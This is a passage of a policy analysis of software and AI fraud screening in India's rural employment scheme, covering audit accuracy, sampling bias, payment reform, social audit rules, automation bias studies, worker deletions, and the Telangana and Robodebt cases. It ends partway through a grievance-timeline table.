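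CAG reports a higher success rate from Uttar Pradesh. Its auditors analysed a social scheme worth about Rs 600 crore and flagged nearly 25 per cent of transactions as high-risk. Field checks confirmed about 85 per cent of these as fraudulent, bogus or ineligible, compared with one in four flags in the muster roll example. The tool in that example would do almost as well if 25 per cent of rolls were fraudulent. With 2,500 fraudulent rolls out of 10,000, it would raise 2,375 flags, and 84 per cent of them would be right. Much of the success in Uttar Pradesh may therefore come from how bad the scheme's records were. The 85 per cent also includes ineligible people, some of whom may have applied by mistake.

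Other successes are even weaker evidence of accuracy. An audit of two schemes for women in Kolkata flagged more than 1,700 suspect beneficiaries, according to the same CAG procedure. Deccan Chronicle's *Chhattisgarh : AI-assisted Audit Uncovers Rs 2 Crore Salary Fraud In Bastar* (2026) reports that police in Chhattisgarh held three of their own officers over salaries allegedly inflated by about Rs 2 crore. These cases are good evidence that screening can find suspects. To judge the tools, we would also need to know how many honest people they flagged and how much fraud they missed, and no published test of screening on the job scheme measures both.

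### What a model learns from past audits

Programmers can train a model on past audit findings instead of writing rules. They give it thousands of old works, each with a label such as "fraud found" or "no fraud found", and it learns which features tend to go with fraud. But auditors can only find fraud in the places they check.

Two blocks might each have 1,000 works, 50 of them fraudulent. Auditors visit 400 works in the first block, which is close to their office, and 40 in the second. If they spot every fraud at the sites they visit, they should find about 20 in the first block and two in the second. A model that counts every unvisited work as honest will estimate that fraud affects 2 per cent of works in the first block and 0.2 per cent in the second. It will rate the first block as ten times riskier, although the true rates are equal. If the auditors then use these ratings to choose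 which works to visit, they will find more fraud in the first block, and the next version of the model will rate that block as riskier still.

Dividing the findings by the number of visits solves the problem in this example, since 20 out of 400 and two out of 40 are both 5 per cent, but only if the auditors chose the works at random within each block. In practice, auditors go where they expect trouble. The 151 works in Himachal Pradesh all had very little labour and came from five districts, so a model trained on them would learn nothing about padded muster rolls on works that people actually built.

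CAG's procedure could make this worse. CAG tells auditors to visit the field only when data analysis raises a specific question, and it reserves about 90 per cent of its compliance audit effort for data-driven audits. This probably finds more fraud per visit, but if those findings are later used to train a model, most of its examples will come from places that earlier software or suspicions had picked out. A modest number of randomly chosen visits would supply better examples and also show how much fraud the screening misses. The ministry's map of unaudited places could also help if officials use it to find gaps in audit coverage.

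The labels may also fail to separate theft from missing paperwork, because an audit objection can be about either. CAG's audit in Odisha found payments in the names of dead people, but also real workers who went unpaid because their details were wrong, according to Down To Earth's *CAG audit finds gross irregularities in implementation of MGNREGA across Odisha*. If both kinds of case are labelled "irregular", the model may learn to flag badly run offices more than dishonest ones. Poor districts with few staff would then get more flags even if theft were no more common there.

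There is no public evidence that any tool for the job scheme learns from past audits, but the ministry's plans for predictive analytics make this a real possibility. The problem is much easier to prevent before training than to fix afterwards.

### Cutting leakage by changing how money moves

The strongest evidence on reducing theft from the job scheme comes from a payment reform that used no prediction. In *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (2020), Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a change in how Bihar paid for MGNREGA work. Before the change, the state passed money down through districts and blocks, and village councils received advances that they accounted for later. Afterward, a council entered the names of the workers it owed and the amounts online, and the state sent that sum directly to the council's account.

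The economists worked with the state government and randomly chose 69 of 195 blocks, in 12 districts with about 33 million people, to use the new system from September 2012 to March 2013. Spending on the programme fell by 24 per cent in the chosen blocks compared with the others. A survey of households found no matching fall in employment, so most of the saving seems to have come from money that had never reached workers. The official database also contained fewer fake households, and the personal wealth that programme officials reported was 10 per cent lower.

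The reform removed some opportunities for fraud and made false claims riskier. District and block officials no longer handled the money on its way to the councils, and a council had to name its workers when it asked for funds, before it had time to fabricate matching paperwork. Since the state made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. When the central government later introduced a similar reform across the country, spending fell by 19 per cent and stayed lower.

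VB-G RAM G already pays workers' accounts directly, so it probably can't make the same saving again. The unbuilt works in Himachal Pradesh show that theft through suppliers' bills continued under electronic payment. A comparable reform for materials might release the money only after an engineer from another block confirms delivery. It would need no fraud score, but it could slow honest projects. Payment delays also increased in Bihar, even though the new system removed two levels of officials.

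## How a flag becomes an audit finding

A flag gives an official a reason to look at a record. To recover money or punish somebody, people still have to visit the site, question the workers, compare their answers with the paperwork and write down a finding. The law sets out these steps in some detail for social audits, but no known rule specifies where a software flag fits into them.

### Who audits the scheme

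Section 20 of the Act makes the gram sabha, or village assembly, responsible for reviewing every work in its area and for conducting regular social audits. Schedule I requires an audit at least once every six months. Villagers can't read six months of bills and muster rolls in one meeting, so teams from the states' social audit units gather the evidence beforehand.

For now, these audits follow rules written for MGNREGA, reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Audit of Schemes Rules, 2011* (2011). The ministry published draft replacements on 7 August 2026, reprinted in full in TaxHeal's *Audit of Scheme Rules 2026* (2026). It finalised its rules on complaints at the start of November, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt notifies grievance redressal rules under VB-G RAM G Act* (2026), but no final audit rules had been found by early December.

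The draft tries to keep the audit units independent. CAG's senior auditor in the state would chair each unit's governing body. The head of the state's rural development department would be a member but could not chair it, and five members would come from civil society groups and academic or training institutions. Audit teams could not include people from the village council under audit. However, the central government would set the terms for appointing each unit's director.

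It would also pay for the audits, up to 1 per cent of the scheme's total spending. If the scheme spends its full Rs 1.51 lakh crore, the limit is about Rs 1,500 crore a year. India has roughly 2.69 lakh village councils, so two audits a year in each would leave at most about Rs 28,000 per audit for training, fieldwork, hearings and reports.

A government can weaken an audit unit by paying it late. CAG's *Monitoring Social Audit and Grievance Redressal* reports that one state's shortfall in social audits rose from 1 per cent in 2019–20 to 57 per cent in 2023–24, and attributes the rise to problems with the release of funds and access to records. The units also need oversight. In August 2026 Madhyamam, a Malayalam newspaper, reported that CAG had found financial misuse in Kerala's social audit society.

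Section 26 lets the central government arrange separate audits of the accounts through rules, in consultation with CAG. Under the draft, a state's local fund auditor or a chartered accountant would check each district's accounts every year, and CAG could do its own audits whenever it saw fit.

These audits can expose faults in the data the software reads. In Jharkhand, CAG found that figures in MGNREGA's software differed from the department's certified accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *CAG detects irregularities in PMAY-G, Jal Jeevan Mission, MGNREGA implementation in Jharkhand* (2026). A program that reads only the scheme's software could flag an honest payment somebody entered wrongly, or miss a payment nobody entered.

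### From a site visit to a recovered rupee

Suppose software flags a muster roll that lists 20 workers for a pond. Under the draft rules, an audit team would ask the people on the roll whether they worked on the days recorded. It would also measure the pond and check the bank statements and bills. If five of the 20 say they never dug there, the team has testimony that contradicts the record.

The team then presents its results to the gram sabha. Elected council members and the scheme's staff must attend and answer questions, and any villager may speak. The District Programme Coordinator, the district's senior official for the scheme, attends as an observer or sends someone. The draft sets a deadline for each step after the meeting.

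| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Audit unit publishes the findings and minutes | 7 days after the gram sabha |
| Officials and council members point out errors | 7 days after publication |
| Audit unit sends the final findings to the Programme Officer | 21 days after the gram sabha |
| Programme Officer reports what action he has taken | 30 days after receiving the findings |
| District Programme Coordinator reports instead, if the Programme Officer hasn't | 30 days more |
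| Public hearing at block level reviews the report | 30 days after the unit receives it |
| Audit unit decides whether to close the case | 15 days after the block hearing |

Even with the extra 30 days, these steps add up to 126 days, or about four months. The draft allows seven months for the whole process and five for recovering the money. Since audits are due every six months, a slow case could still be open when the next audit begins.

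The draft gives only the observer, council members and staff who attended the meeting seven days to point out errors in the published findings. Workers have no similar right, even if the report wrongly records what they said at the gram sabha.

Recovery follows each state's revenue laws. If a preliminary enquiry or a social audit finds initial evidence of financial irregularity, Schedule I also requires the District Programme Coordinator to take legal advice and ensure that a police report is filed. A flag alone doesn't meet that test. The maximum penalty under the Act is Rs 10,000, so stronger punishment has to come from a criminal court or the official's employer.

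### Whether auditors must act on a flag, or villagers may see it

The draft audit rules mention neither AI nor software flags. Social audits must cover all works, including flagged ones, but no provision requires a team to start with those or to explain why it dismissed a flag. CAG's procedure on outliers applies only to its own offices, not to village audit teams.

Villagers have no clear right to see the flags. The village council must hand over its records for a social audit, but the ministry or the block office would probably hold the list of flags. Under the draft, a determined audit unit would have a stronger basis for requesting the list, because the Programme Officer would have to supply any document the unit requires.

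The central government could also add the flags to the draft's public dashboard of audit findings without changing the rules. But publishing unchecked flags would be unwise, because if three in four are wrong, the list would mostly cast suspicion on honest work gangs.

When the central government receives a complaint about a state's scheme or its use of funds, Section 29(2) lets it order an investigation by any agency it chooses, provided it is satisfied that there is a case to look into. If necessary, it can also stop releasing money to the scheme.

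The Act requires a complaint before this power can be used to suspend funds. PIB's explainer says funds can be suspended "where serious irregularities are detected", which makes it sound as if software could trigger a suspension. A flag isn't a complaint in the ordinary sense, but an official who had seen a cluster of flags could easily write one.

Stopping the money also affects people who have done nothing wrong. The central government used the equivalent power in MGNREGA to halt West Bengal's funds in March 2022, and the state's workers went without central money for the scheme for more than three years. The new Act does not cap the length of a stoppage or require the central government to hear the state first. It provides only that the remedial measures should get the scheme working properly within a reasonable time.

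### How much auditors find and how much comes back

Between 2020–21 and 2024–25, social audits found 615,840 cases of misappropriation worth Rs 889.19 crore, according to DT Next. The average case was about Rs 14,400, or 48 days' wages at Rs 300 a day. Sundaram reported in *MGNREGS* that audits of a third of the country's councils found another Rs 110.89 crore in part of 2025–26. In the five earlier years, audits covered between 52.64 and 79.01 per cent of councils annually.

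Authorities used to recover almost none of this money, and although the share has risen, it is still low. The figures in this table come from The Leaflet, The Wire and Sundaram. The periods they cover overlap, and authorities may have recovered some of the money later.

| Period | Found misused | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 to 2020–21 | Rs 935 crore | Rs 12.5 crore | 1.3% |
| 2021–22 | Rs 171 crore | Rs 26 crore | 15% |
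| 2022–23 | Rs 86.2 crore | Rs 18 crore | 21% |
| 2020–21 to part of 2025–26 | Rs 1,000 crore | Rs 122.66 crore | 12% |

The headline of Sundaram's article gives a six-year recovery rate below 10 per cent, but the totals in the article work out to 12 per cent. The rate also depends on which total the recovered money is compared with. For part of 2023–24, auditors reported Rs 27.5 crore, which fell to Rs 9.5 crore after officials acted on some of the cases. The Wire reported a recovery rate of 13.8 per cent, which is the Rs 1.31 crore recovered as a share of the smaller sum. As a share of the larger sum, it is less than 5 per cent.

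The sums found over six years are also small, at about 0.7 per cent of the new scheme's planned spending for a single year. Either there is very little fraud or the audits miss most of it. The savings from Bihar's payment reform make the second look much more likely, at least for the years before direct payment.

With recovery rates this low, finding more fraud does little to reduce the profit from it. Suppose a supervisor steals Rs 14,400, auditors have a 50 per cent chance of proving it, and officials recover 12 per cent of proven losses. On average, he repays Rs 864 and keeps 94 paise of every rupee he stole.

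If better software made detection certain, he would still keep 88 paise. If detection stayed at 50 per cent but officials recovered 60 per cent of proven losses, he would keep 70 paise. This calculation leaves out the fear of losing his job or going to prison, which may matter more to him than repayment, but that fear also depends on what happens after a finding.

Some cases end in serious punishment. In Nandurghat, a village in Maharashtra's Beed district, senior district officials ordered an inquiry after repeated complaints about MGNREGA works. The inquiry uncovered an alleged fraud of Rs 1.03 crore, according to Gajbhiye in *Beed*. Gajbhiye reported in *Beed MGNREGA Scam* that the district council dismissed two officials and began disciplinary action against others.

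### What social audits changed in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh has audited the scheme unusually thoroughly. In the four years to 2020–21, the state's auditors uploaded reports on 31,795 social audits and found Rs 239.31 crore misused, or about Rs 75,000 per audit, according to Lagatar24's *Rs 935 crore misappropriated in NREGA schemes in last four years*. Officials recovered 1.88 per cent of the misused money. They warned or censured 10,454 employees, suspended 551 and dismissed 180, but filed only three police reports.

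Even this was tougher than in Karnataka, where auditors found Rs 173.6 crore misused and the state suspended nobody and filed no police reports.

The main study of whether these audits reduce fraud covers an earlier period, from 2006 to 2010. For *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery* (2014), the economists Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen compiled official reports from up to three rounds of audits in 300 village councils in eight districts of Andhra Pradesh. This let them follow the same places from one round to the next.

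The audits detected many irregularities in wages and materials. Over successive rounds, the amount lost per wage-related irregularity fell modestly, but irregularities in materials increased. The economists found no statistically significant effect on the amount of employment.

The most likely explanation is that some of the fraud changed form. A villager knows whether she worked last Tuesday, so inventing a muster roll entry is risky once auditors start questioning villagers. She is much less likely to know how many bags of cement a drain needed or what they cost. The unbuilt works in Himachal Pradesh fit this pattern, although they come from another state and a later decade.

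The study can't show how much fraud the audits prevented, because it had no comparison group of unaudited councils, and fraud might have grown faster without audits. Auditors may also have become better at examining bills, which would explain some of the increase in materials fraud. Either way, fraud persisted despite repeated audits with weak punishment.

### Choosing 130 checks from 650 flags

An audit team rarely has time to check every flag. The earlier example had 10,000 muster rolls, 650 flags (160 of them right) and 40 missed frauds. Suppose all the rolls come from one block with staff for 130 checks. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the highest-scoring flags are right, and that a check always shows whether a roll is fraudulent.

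| Plan | Fraudulent rolls found, on average | What it shows about missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| The 130 highest scores | 78 | Nothing |
| 130 flags chosen at random | 32 | Nothing |
| 130 rolls chosen at random from all 10,000 | 2 or 3 | Very little |
| The 100 highest scores and 30 random unflagged rolls | 60 | Very little alone, but useful across many blocks |

If a block's staff care only about this month's recoveries, they should check the rolls with the highest scores, because those checks find the most fraud. But they would never visit an unflagged roll, so they wouldn't know how much fraud the software missed. Sixty per cent of their checks could find fraud whether the software had missed 40 fraudulent rolls or 4,000. A supervisor who had learned how to keep his score low would also have no reason to fear a visit.

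The mixed plan finds 18 fewer fraudulent rolls, and in a single block its random checks reveal little about fraud among the unflagged rolls. Only 40 of the 9,350 unflagged rolls are fraudulent, so 30 random checks will most likely find none. That result would still be consistent with a fraud rate of nearly 10 per cent, or almost 900 missed rolls.

The random checks become useful when a state combines them. If 300 similar blocks each check 30 unflagged rolls, the state has 9,000 results and should find about 39 frauds. From these it could estimate that the software misses between 27 and 53 fraudulent rolls per block, which is close enough to the true figure of 40 to judge the tool. The estimate works only if staff choose the rolls by lottery, because checking only the villages nearest the road would show how much fraud the software misses in those villages, not across the block.

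Social audits could supply much of this information at little extra cost, because they are supposed to cover both flagged and unflagged works. If a team that hasn't seen the flags proves fraud on 50 rolls, and the software had flagged 35 of them, the software catches about 70 per cent of the fraud that villagers can recognise. If the team sees the flags first, it will probably spend most of its time on the flagged rolls, and the comparison will overstate the share of fraud the software catches.

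The draft rules require audit units to re-inspect a random share of social audit "cases", but they define a case as an irregularity that an audit has already found. Re-inspecting those can reveal mistaken findings but not fraud that the first audit missed. Another clause requires test audits of the audits' quality. A state could use that clause to revisit a random sample of works that passed.

### Whether AI helps villagers or replaces them

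AI could help social audits most with materials, which villagers find hardest to check. If software finds the same bill number in four villages, the audit teams can ask people there whether the cement arrived. The draft would also put muster rolls, bills and measurement books online in machine-readable form, so a workers' union could run similar comparisons without waiting for the ministry.

Some critics worry that scrutiny will move from the gram sabha to officials' dashboards. The design of the ministry's internal audit portal gives this worry some support. Informatics lists the portal's users as auditors, the organisations they audit, programme divisions, state and district authorities, and approving officials. The list doesn't include villagers. Lokmat Times reported that a key feature of an earlier internal audit portal was direct access for the ministry's most senior civil servant.

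The steering committee in the May draft rules has a similar gap. Nitnaware (2026), in *Centre issues draft rules for VB-GRAMG*, reported an expert's criticism that the committee has no room for workers or civil society groups. The August audit rules are better in this respect because they could give civil society several seats on each audit unit's governing body.

The government says that villagers, as well as officials, will be able to monitor works directly through a three-level system, which Punjabi Jagran's *VB-G RAM G ਯੋਜਨਾ 'ਚ ਵੱਡਾ ਫੈਸਲਾ* (2026) described in July. MGNREGA had village monitoring committees with much the same purpose. In one state, none of the committees in the councils that auditors checked had submitted a monitoring report, according to CAG's *Monitoring, Grievance redressal and Social Audit*.

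Hindustan Times' *Ombudspersons must attend at least 3 gram sabhas a month* (2026) reported that guidelines issued in November 2026 require each district's ombudsperson to attend at least three social audit hearings a month. This lets some villagers put their case to an official from outside the block. But in a district with 500 councils, each audited twice a year, the minimum of 36 hearings a year would be less than 4 per cent of the total.

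So far, the critics' case is stronger, because the officials' portal is already working while many village audits don't take place. This gap has more to do with money and rules than with the software. The ministry could require block offices to send each audit team the flags for its village once the team has finished its interviews. The team would then have to tell the gram sabha which flags it had checked and what it had found.

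## Who decides, and what happens to someone wrongly flagged

If software wrongly flags a pond, the village can usually dig it a month later, but a wrongly flagged worker goes without money she has already earned. As Hindustan Times reported it, the July assurance that people would make the final decision covered only projects. Decisions about attendance, wages and registration depend instead on the Act, a few notices and circulars, and the settings of the attendance app.

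### The official behind each decision

The Act, as published by India Code, names an official for most decisions but rarely mentions software. This table draws on the Act, the ministry's statements about the attendance app, NMMS, and the ministry's January 2025 procedure for deleting workers.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they have to go on | Time allowed | Can they overrule the software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
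| Sanction a village work | Programme Officer | The approved plan, the estimate and the national register | 30 days | Yes |
| Mark a worker present | Authorised person at the site, usually the mate | The worker herself and the app's face match | The same day | Unclear after a failed match |
| Release wages held over a photograph | Nobody named publicly | Photographs, muster roll and measurement book | No published limit | Yes, but the grounds are unpublished |
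| Measure the work | Authorised technical staff | The site itself | 3 days after the muster roll closes | Yes |
| Cancel a job card | Nobody named in the Act; the village council keeps the register | A draft list, objections and the gram sabha's view | 30 days' notice | Yes, and only three grounds are valid |
| Settle a complaint | Programme Officer | The complaint, the records and a site visit | 7 days | Yes |

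The technician who measures the work has the strongest grounds for disagreeing with a flag, because he can inspect the digging himself and the Act makes his measurement the only basis for pay. But his measurement can't show who did the digging.

The mate is in the weakest position because he may be unable to mark a woman present even if he has known her for twenty years. LibTech India researchers Venkateswarlu Kuruva and Chakradhar Buddha wrote in The Wire's *The Aadhaar e-KYC Has Led to the Silent Shrinking* (2025) that from 1 November 2025 the app accepted attendance only for workers who had completed e-KYC, the check of identity against Aadhaar. The ministry, however, described e-KYC that month as merely "facilitative". If the researchers are right about the app, nobody at the worksite could make the final decision about a worker without e-KYC.

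### When a hold becomes a decision

A worker can go unpaid without a formal rejection if software flags a photograph as suspicious and nobody verifies it. Chouhan, the rural development minister, said in October that officials hold wage lists until somebody has verified any suspicious photograph.

The delay depends on the length of the queue. The block in the earlier example has 650 flagged muster rolls, of which 490 are honest. If its staff can check 130 a week, they will get through 260 in the fortnight before wages are due, leaving 390 unchecked. If they check the rolls in random order, about 294 of those 390 will be honest. At 20 workers and Rs 36,000 a roll, nearly 5,900 people will be waiting for about Rs 1.06 crore they have earned.

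Under rules in force since July, all wages must go through the scheme's computer system or another notified platform, and cash payments need the central government's permission, according to Telangana Today's *New VB-G RAM G rules lay out MGNREGS transition framework* (2026). This prevents some theft, but it also means that local officials have no way to pay a worker whose wages are wrongly held.

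Officials also have little reason to hurry. The state must recover compensation for late wages from whoever caused the delay, but for a work gang owed Rs 36,000 this is only Rs 18 a day. A month's delay would cost the official Rs 540. If he releases payment on the roll without checking it and it turns out to be false, he may have to explain the loss of Rs 36,000. The Act protects him from lawsuits over either decision if he acts in good faith, but his superiors may still blame him.

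The ministry could reverse the default, so that wages go out on the fifteenth day unless a named official has recorded a reason to stop them. In the example, this would pay the 294 honest gangs on time but also release money for about 96 fraudulent rolls, worth up to Rs 35 lakh. Authorities recover so little of what auditors find that most of this money would probably be lost. If one photograph is suspect, it might work better to hold only that worker's Rs 1,800 and pay the other 19 people on the roll.

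### Whether officials overrule software

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 human oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to make the corrections these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty tool and then blame front-line staff for the tool's mistakes. Before an agency starts using a tool, Green would require it to publish evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

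Part of his case rests on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Recent experiments give some support to this concern:

- Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission, had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. They followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.
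- Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked nearly 2,800 people to review an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. When reviewers had to supply a correction for each error they spotted, they accepted more of the wrong suggestions.
- Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a chatbot on six cases, in a trial of automation bias. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the rest.

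The labelling experiment is probably the most relevant to wages, because an official who agrees with a flag may not have to do anything, while one who disagrees may have to visit the village, write a report and sign it.

None of these people were checking muster rolls, though, and a study that included civil servants had more encouraging results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with government employees, for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert, though officials may still defer too much to both.

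*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, is the best reply to Green. It examines a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

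Those call workers had information that the score didn't capture, including what the caller had just told them. They were also trained, and such judgements were their main job. A Programme Officer who visits the pond and talks to the gang is in a similar position. If he only looks at the same blurred photograph again, he is unlikely to do better than the software, however much authority he has.

The ministry could find out which of these is happening by publishing how often each block clears its flags. If three flags in four are wrong, officials who check properly should clear about three-quarters of all flags. A block that confirms 95 per cent either has much better software than the example assumed or is confirming flags without checking them. A state could find out which by adding some muster rolls it knows to be honest to the queue and counting how many the officials clear.

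### Workers who disappeared from the rolls

In 2022–23, while the ministry was pushing councils to meet a deadline for linking workers to Aadhaar for payments, states deleted 5.49 crore workers from MGNREGA's rolls, up from 1.49 crore the year before, according to ministry figures in The Week's *Over 16 lakh MGNREGS workers deleted in Oct-Nov 10 lakh added* (2025). Officials recorded many of them as "not willing to work" without the gram sabha hearing that the law required, according to LibTech India's *Sharp Fall in Worker Rolls During the Transition from MGNREGA* (2026). Unwillingness to work isn't one of the new Act's three grounds for cancelling a job card.

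A smaller surge in deletions came with e-KYC. Between 10 October and 14 November 2025, officials deleted about 27 lakh workers and added 10.5 lakh, according to LibTech India's *MGNREGA Worker Deletions* (2025). In the previous six months, additions had exceeded deletions by 83.6 lakh. The number of active workers (those who had worked at least one day in the past three years) fell by about 6 lakh. Most of the losses were in Andhra Pradesh, where the total number of workers fell by 11.4 per cent in six weeks, as LibTech India (2025) reported separately.

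The ministry disputed the count. Chouhan told Parliament that states had deleted 16.3 lakh workers in those five weeks and added 10.84 lakh. His figure for deletions is almost the same as LibTech's net fall of 16.5 lakh (27 lakh deleted minus 10.5 lakh added), so one side may have confused deletions with the net fall.

The ministry's own total for the year fits LibTech's count somewhat better. The ministry reported 54 lakh deletions between April and 5 December, and LibTech had counted 15.2 lakh by the end of September, which leaves about 39 lakh for the next 66 days. If only 16.3 lakh of those came in the disputed 36 days, officials must have deleted workers faster in the other 30 days, when nobody reported a surge.

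Chouhan and his junior minister, Kamlesh Paswan, also said that officials cannot delete job cards because of the attendance app, unlinked bank accounts or missing e-KYC. That is a fair description of the rules, but Kuruva and Buddha argue that officials deleted cards for these reasons anyway because it was the quickest way to meet a target. Suppose 700 of a council's 1,000 workers have completed e-KYC. If the council deletes 200 of the others, the completion rate rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent without anyone new being verified.

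The evidence for this is suggestive but far from conclusive. Tamil Nadu had one of the highest e-KYC rates but deleted only about 30,500 workers. A good identity check should lead to some deletions, because it exposes people who have died or never existed. The fall in active workers isn't conclusive either, because an invented worker recorded as earning wages last year also counts as active.

The speed of the deletions is harder to defend. The January 2025 procedure requires a draft list 30 days in advance, individual notices, time for objections and gram sabha scrutiny, then 90 days to appeal. Kuruva and Buddha say the steps before the appeal period take at least 45 to 60 days. Councils could not have completed them by mid-November unless they had published their lists in September.

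Many of the people affected were also away from home. Narappa, a worker from Kurnool in Andhra Pradesh, was picking cotton in neighbouring Karnataka when the drive began. Nearly 1,000 workers from his district had left in the same week. He told the researchers he didn't know whether his e-KYC was complete and couldn't go back to find out.

The worker rolls shrank again when VB-G RAM G replaced MGNREGA. LibTech found that the number of registered workers fell by 67.6 lakh and the number of active workers by 26.3 lakh between 29 June and 14 July 2026. These are net changes, and the records don't show why any particular worker is no longer listed.

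Telangana lost 14 per cent of its active workers in that fortnight and Uttar Pradesh nearly 8 per cent, but Tamil Nadu lost only 0.1 per cent. A rule built into the national software would probably have affected the states more evenly, so decisions by state or local officials seem a more likely cause. According to the study site SuperKalam, the ministry replied that states must follow the official procedure when they delete workers.

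Under official guidance in May, nobody should be refused work merely because their e-KYC was pending. But LibTech India pointed out that the guidance gave little practical detail on how officials would move these workers to the new scheme, spot anyone left out or restore them promptly. By late August, according to Civilsdaily's *All workers shifted to VB-G RAM G; e-KYC is not mandatory*, the ministry said it had moved every MGNREGA worker to the new scheme, whether or not their e-KYC was complete. It also said that pending e-KYC did not stop anyone from asking for work or getting it, and that an exception route existed.

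At that point, about 57 lakh of the 10.84 crore active workers still had no e-KYC. LibTech had also recorded 10.84 crore active workers on 29 June, before the number fell. Either the missing workers had returned to the rolls by August or the ministry was using an old figure.

The ministry says e-KYC takes less than 30 seconds. The 57 lakh workers still unverified after almost a year come to about 21 per village council, or roughly ten minutes' work for each council, so the time a scan takes can't be the main obstacle. Migration, poor connections and outdated Aadhaar photographs are more likely causes.

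### Food rations in Jharkhand and Telangana

LibTech's counts can't separate genuine workers from false entries, but studies of food rations come closer to doing so. In the Jharkhand trial by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, which covered an area with around 15 million ration recipients, compulsory biometric checks did not reduce theft and caused people with unlinked identity numbers to lose about a tenth of their benefits.

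In the trial's second stage, the state began using the biometric sales records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and sent the shop that much less. Theft then fell substantially, but so did the amount of food that households received. Some dealers had presumably already sold the grain that their records showed in stock, so their customers bore part of the loss. The economists didn't randomise the start of this stage, so the evidence for its effects is weaker than for those of the first. Still, a system that looks for fraud can reduce it and harm honest people at the same time, and measuring only the money saved would miss that harm.

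Telangana's Samagra Vedika system is closer to AI. It combines records from about 30 government databases and links entries that appear to belong to the same person. This is difficult because many people share names and officials spell them differently. The state used the system to find families who were too well off for subsidised food.

Telangana's Samagra Vedika system wrongly identified a rickshaw puller as a car's owner, apparently because he and the real owner had similar names, and his family lost its ration card. Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi reported the case in Al Jazeera's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). The state cancelled more than 18.6 lakh ration cards without notice between 2014 and 2019, though it used Samagra Vedika for only part of that period.

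In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in the field. About 4.9 lakh families applied. By July that year, officials had reviewed 205,734 applications and found 15,471 of the families (7.5 per cent) eligible. The true error rate could be lower, because families who knew they were eligible had more reason to apply. It could also be higher, because families who had moved, died out or given up did not apply.

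For the jobs scheme, whether officials investigate before or after acting on a flag may matter more than the system's accuracy. Telangana cancelled the cards first and investigated years later, after a court told it to. Even if the system was right more than nine times in ten, thousands of eligible families went without cheap food in the meantime.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly flagged people without using AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared people's welfare payments with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records gave only annual income, so the system often divided the annual figure by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

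Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and demand some of her benefits back. If she could not produce old payslips, the debt would stand. Officials used to check such mismatches by hand, but the new system removed most of those checks and sent far more letters.

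The government later conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 443,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

Australia's Robodebt reclaimed money that people had already received, sometimes years earlier, while a flag on a muster roll in the Indian scheme delays wages for last week's work. Robodebt also applied a single faulty formula to everyone, so one court case could end it. NMMS errors come from thousands of phones, photographs and village offices, so one worker's successful case does little to help workers at other sites.

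In both India and Australia, the person under suspicion has to disprove the computer's finding. The facts are easier to check in India, because engineers, mates and neighbours can say whether someone was digging last week, whereas an Australian clerk had no easy way to learn what a student earned in a particular fortnight three years earlier. But this helps little unless someone asks these witnesses.

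### One worker's complaint

Suppose a worker digs for six days at Rs 300 a day, the minimum rate since July. The software flags her afternoon photograph because it closely resembles Monday's, and she doesn't receive her Rs 1,800. At the national average wage of Rs 327.40 a day, reported in Vikaspedia's *State wise wage rate for unskilled manual workers*, the unpaid amount would be Rs 1,964.

Under Section 5 of the Act, a worker should be paid within a fortnight of doing the work, and there is no exception for flagged records. Compensation for late payment starts only after the sixteenth day from the closing of the muster roll, so she may get none if her wages are only a few days late.

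Meena can complain to the Programme Officer. Section 23 requires him to enter a dispute about the village council in a register and settle it within seven days. Schedule I gives him seven working days, including a spot check, and fifteen days for the remedy. He must also tell her the result in writing. Under the May draft in the Ministry of Rural Development's *Seeking objection/suggestion on draft for VB G RAM G Grievance Redressal Rules* (2026), she could complain orally or by telephone, and no office could refuse to register her complaint because of its form or language. She would get a dated receipt and a tracking number. The ministry has since issued final rules, which may differ.

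This process has two weaknesses. First, the Programme Officer is responsible for paying wages on time, so he may be judging a delay in his own office, and no provision transfers the case to someone else at the first stage. Second, if he decides that the app is at fault, Section 23 requires him to forward the complaint to the authority concerned and inform Meena, but it sets no deadline for that authority. She could still rely on the Schedule, under which an unresolved complaint automatically moves up a level after fifteen days.

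If the Programme Officer rejects her complaint, Meena has 45 days to appeal to the District Programme Coordinator, and after that to a state authority. Each must decide within 30 days. This table shows how long she could wait if she acts quickly, everyone else uses all the time allowed, and she wins only at the final appeal.

| Days after the muster roll closes | What happens | Compensation so far |
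|---|---|---|
| 17 | Meena complains | Rs 0.90 |
| 24 | The Programme Officer rejects her complaint | Rs 7.20 |
| 25 | She appeals to the District Programme Coordinator | Rs 8.10 |
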